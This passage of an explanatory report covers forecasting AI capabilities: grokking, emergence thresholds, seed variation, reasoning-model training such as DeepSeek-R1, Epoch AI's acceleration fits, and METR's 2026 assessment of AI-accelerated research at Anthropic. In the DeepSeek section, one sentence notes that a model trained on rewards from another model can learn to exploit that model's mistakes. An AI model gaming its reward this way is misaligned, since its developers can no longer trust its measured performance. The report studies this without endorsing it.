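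In theoretical work on a simplified transformer and task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*). Doubling the length of the text would make the wait about four times as long. Nobody has a comparable formula for skills such as writing software.

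### Grokking

The delay can be far longer. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of artificial problems. Some networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on new problems long after they had memorised the training examples. A common example is addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 gives 110 − 97 = 13. A network trains on some of the 9,409 possible sums and is tested on the rest.

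In one set-up in *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a transformer trained on 45% or 60% of the sums needed around 6,000 passes through them before it could solve the others. Its training accuracy was already close to perfect, so that measure alone gave no sign of the coming change.

One explanation is that a network needs more capacity for every extra answer it memorises, while a general rule takes the same capacity however many examples it covers. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and with enough examples this penalty pushes the network towards the rule. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation. They show that early in training, when the network behaves like a simpler type of statistical model, it can't generalise unless it sees a fixed share of all possible sums. It leaves this stage only after it has fitted the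 training data, and can then find a solution that works with far fewer examples.

Recent experiments suggest that grokking depends on special conditions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found it only within a narrow range of weight decay. Too little or too much prevented the network from generalising. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks of about 12,000 parameters memorised only slightly before they generalised. According to a summary of earlier research in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), grokking should not occur with unlimited data. Large language models are closer to that case, because they train on vast amounts of text and usually can't memorise most of it. But Du and colleagues point out that a model could already have fitted one pattern, such as addition, while still learning the rest of its text.

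A model can learn skills suddenly even if its loss curve is smooth. Michaud and colleagues hypothesized in 2023 that language modelling consists of many separate small skills, and that larger networks learn more of them. If a model learns thousands of these skills at different times, each one barely changes the average loss. But the model would still fail a task that requires several of them until it had learned the last one.

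### Predicting a skill from the loss

If small models sometimes succeed at a task, developers can extrapolate from their success rates to predict how a larger model will do, as OpenAI did for part of a programming test before it finished training GPT-4. Predicting a skill is much harder when every existing model scores at chance.

To study how performance depends on loss, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, MMLU, C-Eval and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

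Such a threshold can give a rough date for when an ability will appear. Suppose today's best model has a loss of 2.4. Under the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, reaching the threshold of 2.2 takes about 5.7 times as much compute, or about 15 months if compute grows fourfold a year. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by watching models cross it, so they did not predict it and report no forecast error. The value of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. They warn that extrapolating from models whose loss is still above the threshold can't reveal the abilities that appear below it.

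### Predicting a skill by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to locate a threshold before any model had crossed it. They observed that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. They described performance with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then fitted an "emergence law" for how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

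E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the data. In an invented case with α equal to 1, the skill appears at a loss of 2.6 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples and at 2.4 with 400. Each tenfold cut in data therefore lowers E, the loss at which the skill appears, by 0.2. With four examples, few enough to fit in a prompt, the skill should appear at 2.0. The weaker models used for fine-tuning never have to reach that loss.

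The researchers applied this to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks they tried (MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a grammar test), the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases, the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute at which the skill appeared.

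These errors are larger than they look. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, a difference of 0.1 near a loss of 2.2 corresponds to about 2.5 times as much compute, or eight months of growth at the fourfold yearly rate. At that rate, the fourfold lead in compute gives one year of warning. Larger models had already succeeded on all four benchmarks. The method requires someone to suspect a particular skill and collect examples of it, so it can't be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

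### The role of chance

Forecasts of this kind assume that two models trained in the same way will learn the same skills. Zhao and colleagues tested this by repeating training with different random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting parameters and the order of its data. They trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the models either succeeded or largely failed, with few in between.

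A gradual change in the chance of learning a skill can look sudden. Suppose the chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size may see three failures followed by two successes and conclude that the fourth size is the threshold. With other random seeds, the first success could come at the second size. In the experiment, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

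There was also a real threshold at three layers or two attention heads per layer, where successful runs first appeared quite abruptly. Most networks of that size still failed, so a researcher with only one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model. They reset the last layer of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model, 80 times with different random values and trained each copy further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near 0% because they didn't give valid answers, while others scored 25% or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about as well as guessing or better. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, so strict scoring didn't cause it. The ordinary training loss showed no split, so it couldn't be used to tell which copies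 had learned the format.

Resetting one layer takes less compute than training from scratch, but it is an imperfect substitute. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) instead uses Pythia, a set of open language models with ten full training runs at each size. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters, at widely varying points in training but earlier on average in the larger models. The study dates a skill from the moment the correct answer becomes the model's first choice, which makes any change look abrupt but can't explain why some runs never learned the skill.

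If the largest models vary from seed to seed in the same way, even a perfect method could give only the probability that a skill will appear in the next one. Nobody knows how much they vary, because training one dozens of times would cost too much. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a September preprint, however, claims to make forecasts for individual seeds, with calibrated margins of error.

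Researchers have not settled how sudden or unpredictable such leaps are, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes their suddenness as contested. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that it is "hard to predict" whether capabilities will keep improving at their recent pace. They think a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration are all plausible by 2030.

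## Reasoning models, 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. It reasoned at length before answering and did far better than earlier models at competition mathematics and programming. The ECI, Epoch AI's index of AI capability, has risen roughly twice as fast since 2024 as before. Reasoning models are the leading explanation for the acceleration, but other things changed in the same months, and the fitted dates don't quite match.

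### o1 and GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's main general-purpose model at the time. The largest differences were in programming contests and on the AIME, a US mathematics exam for strong high-school students. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on the day of the announcement and the full model in December.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
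|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among people | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU exam questions | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% elsewhere in the announcement, but o1's lead is very large with either figure. The gain on MMLU was small because GPT-4o was already near the maximum score.

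Two charts in the announcement show o1's AIME accuracy rising smoothly with compute. One plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, and the other against the compute the model uses to think about each problem. Both charts have logarithmic compute axes, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute. Developers could now scale up both kinds of compute as well as pretraining.

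OpenAI's o1 scored 74% on the AIME when it answered each problem once, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 answers. Extra attempts help even more when something reliable can check them. A version of o1 with further training in programming scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems when allowed 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when allowed 10,000.

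The improvement was uneven. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and discusses why they were so far behind o1's results on the AIME.

### How the training works

OpenAI described its method only in outline. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with no further training in how to answer questions. They told it to write out its reasoning before answering, but didn't show it how to reason. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

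At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. A program then checked the final answers, by comparing them with a known result in mathematics or by running the code on test cases in programming. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The computer then compared each solution with the others for the same problem:

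Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for solution i. Training makes the tokens in that solution more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Other terms in the method limit how much the model can change in one step. The table applies the formula to a group of 16 solutions, leaving out the format reward.

| Correct solutions out of 16 | A for a correct solution | A for a wrong solution |
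|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | no adjustment |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | no adjustment | – |

A rare success receives a large boost. If all the solutions fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The most useful problems are those it solves only some of the time.

During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. It increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens.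 Anyone who saw only the accuracy curve could have mistaken that jump for a new ability.

Reinforcement learning probably did not create all of these habits from nothing. DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

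R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first round of reinforcement learning used only fixed rules to assign rewards, and a later round added rewards from models trained on preferences. The extra stages raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, from 24.7% to 87.6%, but raised the AIME score by only two points.

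The method depends on checking answers reliably. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its set of about 80,000 reasoning problems because it was too difficult to determine whether a proof was correct. Essays have no fixed scoring rule, and if another model assigns the reward, the model in training can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. DeepSeek therefore limited training with model-assigned rewards to a few hundred steps. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where each test takes a long time to run, and reported no huge gain there.

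### Familiar ingredients

Most of the method behind reasoning models was familiar by 2024. In 2022, researchers found that chain-of-thought prompting, which puts worked examples with intermediate steps in the prompt, helps language models solve more problems. Others found that adding "Let's think step by step" could be enough, without examples. Taking the most common of several answers was also established. Since at least 2022, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning with rewards based on human preferences to make language models more helpful. As ARC Prize notes, o1 applied chains of thought during training as well as in use.

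Automated theorem proving was an even closer precedent. On the day of the announcement, Rute commented in the chat thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024) that the new model's approach was very reminiscent of theorem-proving programs, which combine a search for proofs with reinforcement learning on their own results.

Training by trial and error may have become practical only once pretrained models improved. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 1.6% if p is one in a thousand, 15% if it is one in a hundred, and 93% at R1-Zero's starting rate of 15.6%. These figures are only a guide because real problems differ in difficulty, but they show how the same method can go from nearly useless to efficient as the underlying model improves. A well-informed observer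 in 2023 could have named the ingredients and measured success rates on hard problems, but would have had to try the training to find out how much it added.

### The break in Epoch AI's index

To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with one bend:

y = a + b·t + c·max(t − t₀, 0)

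Here y is the record score, t is time and t₀ is the date of the bend. The rate is b before that date and b + c after it. In the best fit, the record score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Later rate, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
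| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable numbers. After a standard correction for this, the data favoured the bend by a factor of about 5.7. Epoch AI also redrew the data at random, and the bend was favoured in about 80% of these trials. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence, because Ho and colleagues found that a similar test often detects accelerations that are not there. METR's time horizon also shows an acceleration of 40% in October 2024, which provides some support.

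This analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one. A smooth upward curve could have fitted just as well, which would mean progress had been speeding up gradually, without any particular event in 2024.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested that possibility by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

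| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Two separate lines | one for reasoning models and one for other models |
| Bent line | a single line or one with a bend, whichever the data support better |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at t₀ |

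The researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later ones. They then added one observation at a time and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. This penalises curves that fit the known points closely but predict later ones poorly, as flexible curves often do.

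Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and two separate lines gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models jumped to a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact shape of the trend remains uncertain.

The success of the two lines also doesn't mean anyone could have predicted the break this way, because extending the second line requires scores from several reasoning models, and there were none in August 2024. The curve is more useful for describing progress up to 2026 and projecting it forward from there.

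Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If reasoning models had become better at everything, progress should have sped up here too. However, the data include only about a year of models from before the first reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

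A later update by Epoch AI, with data from September 2026, allows an estimate of the jump's size. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 points and the line for other models was at 132.6. The line for other models was rising by 6.4 points a year, so the 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress. Reasoning models also improved faster, and by June 2026 they were 18 points above the extended line for other models, or nearly three years ahead. The faster pace has therefore mattered more than the jump, though the older line might not have continued at the same rate.

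### What caused the change of pace

The most obvious problem with crediting reasoning models for the bend in the ECI is that the bend comes five months before the release of o1-preview. The 90% interval for the bend's date also ends before that release.

The method may explain much of this. A bent line has no gap at the bend, so it can represent a change of pace but not a jump. If scores suddenly rise to a higher level, the fitted line has to bend before the rise to reach that level. In Epoch AI's update, the reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other line at the beginning of February 2024. A bent line also has to pass close to the scores of models released that spring and summer, so it would bend somewhat later. A jump in September would therefore produce a bend around April.

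METR's time horizons don't clearly date the break either. Epoch AI's fit puts it in October, a month after o1-preview. Another analysis of METR's data, which repeatedly removed a random fifth of the points, typically put it in late April.

A more serious difficulty is that models without long reasoning also improved quickly in 2024. On Epoch AI's scores, the best of them gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11.1 points in the next year, up to GPT-4.5. The trend line of 6 points a year for these models averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. The early scores are uncertain enough that the first year may not have been flat, but 11 points is well above the average rate and closer to the reasoning models' rate. Measured against this faster rate, the jump shrinks from nine months to about five.

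Horizons for software tasks also make it clear that long reasoning was not the only way to make rapid progress. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's results, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had a 50% horizon of 30 minutes. The horizon for o1-preview, a reasoning model released a month earlier, was 22 minutes. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this does not prove that Claude was better.

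The best evidence that reasoning training itself has a large effect comes from comparing models built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek trained both its ordinary V3 model and its reasoning model R1 from one such base and released them less than a month apart.

| Model without long reasoning | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
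| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

R1's advantage over V3 equals about a year of progress at the older rate. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning stage took 6.1 × 10²³ operations, only about 18% of what DeepSeek had used on V3. By contrast, a typical year of progress before 2024 included a roughly fourfold increase in training compute as well as better methods. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* similarly attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o to a major innovation in method without much more training compute.

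These comparisons still combine two effects, because reasoning models have had more reinforcement learning and also use far more computing on each answer. The ECI does not adjust for the cost of answering, so gains from higher spending on each question count as progress. Epoch AI acknowledges that longer reasoning, greater spending on answers and heavier use of reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months of each other, and that its split between reasoning and other models is imperfect.

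Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may also have started before models wrote long solutions. That would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at programming and why the pace of progress seemed to change before o1. Developers had also been improving their training data, which could have produced the same pattern. Companies haven't disclosed enough about their training in 2024 to separate these explanations.

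The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. This points to reinforcement learning as the cause, although better pretraining data could also have favoured these subjects. It also suggests that the doubling of the pace may not apply to work such as writing or legal advice, where answers are harder to check.

Reasoning models therefore probably account for the jump and much of the faster progress that followed. The improvement in other models during 2024 suggests that progress had started to speed up before reasoning models appeared.

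### Whether the faster pace can last

Reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it took up little of the training budget. OpenAI trained o3, its reasoning model of April 2025, with ten times as much compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. That figure probably refers to the reasoning stage alone. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* examines how long increases of this size could continue.

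The table shows why they must eventually become expensive. It sets pretraining compute at 100 and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold in each row.

| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Increase in total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.1 | – |
| 1 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first increases in reinforcement learning compute add almost nothing to total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by five and a half. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total, and the extra progress it brought should fade.

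Estimates from 2025 suggest that developers were approaching this point. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts typical reasoning stages at 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, while the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. But Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o3 took about 10% of the compute of pretraining, and a slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied up to 100% for that model. These figures are rough, partly because companies define reasoning training differently.

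Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that scaling up reinforcement learning brings poor returns. Using OpenAI's published results, he calculates that it takes about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute for answering. By that estimate, ten times more reinforcement learning helps only about as much as three times more compute for answering. Ord concludes that large increases in reinforcement learning will soon be impractical, and that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

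If reinforcement learning had kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have caught up with pretraining around August 2025, and progress should then have slowed. The ECI shows no slowdown up to June 2026. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI also finds that a straight line of 14 points a year fits the whole period well.

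The prediction of an early slowdown has failed on this measure, though the reasoning behind it may still be sound. Companies may have scaled up reinforcement learning more slowly than the jump from o1 to o3 suggested, in which case they would reach the limit later. They may also have turned to other sources of progress, such as longer answers, better training problems or, though the evidence is disputed, help from AI systems in the research.

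Using more computing to answer each question has clearly contributed to the trend. OpenAI's Pro models use more per question than the ordinary versions. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, or about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. That gain is too small to explain the whole trend, but it fits Ord's expectation that gains will increasingly depend on what users pay for each answer.

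## Claude Mythos Preview and AI-assisted research, 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. It scored well above the trend set by the company's earlier models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI systems were helping with the research. It is too early to judge either claim with hindsight, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence.

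### Five months above the trend

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes some of the company's internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared with those on the public index.

Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos Preview. In its system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its earlier leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. Dividing the gap by the slope gives

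5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

Opus 4.6 had come out on 5 February. If it was on the line, Anthropic made about seven months of progress in two.

One high score could be a jump or the first point on a steeper line. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tried fitting lines with a bend, and the result depended heavily on which model it chose as the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
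|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model is d points above an old line with slope b, and the bend is T years before that model. The new line has to make up the whole gap in that time:

later slope = b + d/T

If the gap is 5.8 points and the old slope is 13.6 points a year, a bend two months back gives a later slope of 48 points a year, 3.6 times the old one. A bend four and a half months back gives 29 points a year, and a bend a year back gives 19. Anthropic's figures differ because it refitted the line each time, but they also show a steeper later slope when the bend is more recent.

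The steepest estimate is the most sensitive to small changes in score or timing, because only two months separate the bend from the new model. One extra point on the AECI adds 6 points a year to the slope. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the slope would have been 32 instead of 48. The ratio of 4.28 is therefore a poor guide to the future pace. The five-month gap is a better summary because it doesn't depend on a choice of breakpoint.

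Anthropic credited the gain to its human researchers rather than to help from AI, but it did not disclose what they had done. Some outside observers suspected that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model than the Opus series. If a company starts training a larger class of model, its scores would jump once and then keep rising at roughly the old rate.

### Evidence against a wider acceleration

Opus 4.7, the best model that Anthropic offered to the public, was about 1 point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead, which is within the margin of error. This is only weak evidence against an acceleration, because Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model and researchers had probably done most of the work on it before they could use Mythos Preview.

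Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that the line is steeper because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. On this view, the best models in the world kept improving at the same rate. The public ECI fits this well, since its record score rose hardly any faster after August 2025 than in the year before.

The distinction between one company and the whole field also matters for revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and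 grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

Mythos Preview drew much of its attention for its cyber skills, but the evidence on them is split. Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, while a pooled estimate put it less than one month ahead. These estimates differ by more than the jump on the AECI.

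Even the blog thezvi, whose author believes progress is speeding up, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. That was a reasonable reading in the summer of 2026. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

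The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

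The comparison period starts around the 2024 acceleration, so the estimate implies a second one. But METR also lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this gap arose either because Anthropic's early scores may have understated what its models could do, or because other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The first would mean that part of the measured acceleration is an artefact. The second would presumably mean that 1.4 is too low, because the other companies' scores would exaggerate their progress.

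Estimates of the acceleration had been rising for weeks. In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the figure at 1.5 or more, as thezvi notes. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, still unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These models were the main new evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October.

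These later models matter because data from Mythos Preview alone could not show whether progress had jumped or changed pace. The table compares two simple scenarios. In one, Anthropic jumps ahead by five months in April 2026 and then continues at the old rate. In the other, it progresses at 1.9 times the old rate from October 2025.

| Date | Months ahead after a single jump | Months ahead at 1.9 times the old rate |
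|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0 | 3.6 |
| April 2026 | 5 | 5.4 |
| July 2026 | 5 | 8.1 |
| October 2026 | 5 | 10.8 |

A jump and a faster pace of progress would have led to nearly the same level by April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The February model, Opus 4.6, fits a jump better, because Anthropic's scores had followed a straight line until then. METR's finding that two years of progress happened in one fits a faster pace. With so few models, it is also hard to rule out a jump in spring followed by a moderately faster pace.

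### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have been important. Anthropic could have kept increasing training compute at the old rate, which would support continued progress but wouldn't explain why progress sped up.

METR's best guess is that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. On these figures, AI sped up the work by a factor of about 1.6. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration at the end of 2025.

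The change surprised some of the people who measured it. METR had expected a marked acceleration to require an unusually large increase in other inputs, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Interviewees told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than doing research by itself, though there were signs that independent AI research would soon play a larger role.

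Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure The Indian Express gives for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse answer options and question wording.

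Even an accurate productivity figure would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity, since research also depends on compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold gain would speed it up 1.6-fold by Anthropic's estimate and 2.7-fold by Greenblatt's. METR's figure falls between the two, so the surveys are compatible with a doubling but are weak evidence for it.

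Like most benchmarks, the AECI also includes only tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower. However, METR saw hints that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index sometimes understated the models' practical effects.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could say only that material had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

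Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

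That is a serious argument for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents readers from checking the cause, the part of the finding that matters most for a forecast. They can at least see the outline of the AECI trend. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public received a conclusion without the evidence, and adds that Anthropic told the public less about the acceleration in August than it had written in private.

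In a risk report that month, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its warning threshold. One of the private indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still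 leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

### A threshold met in advance

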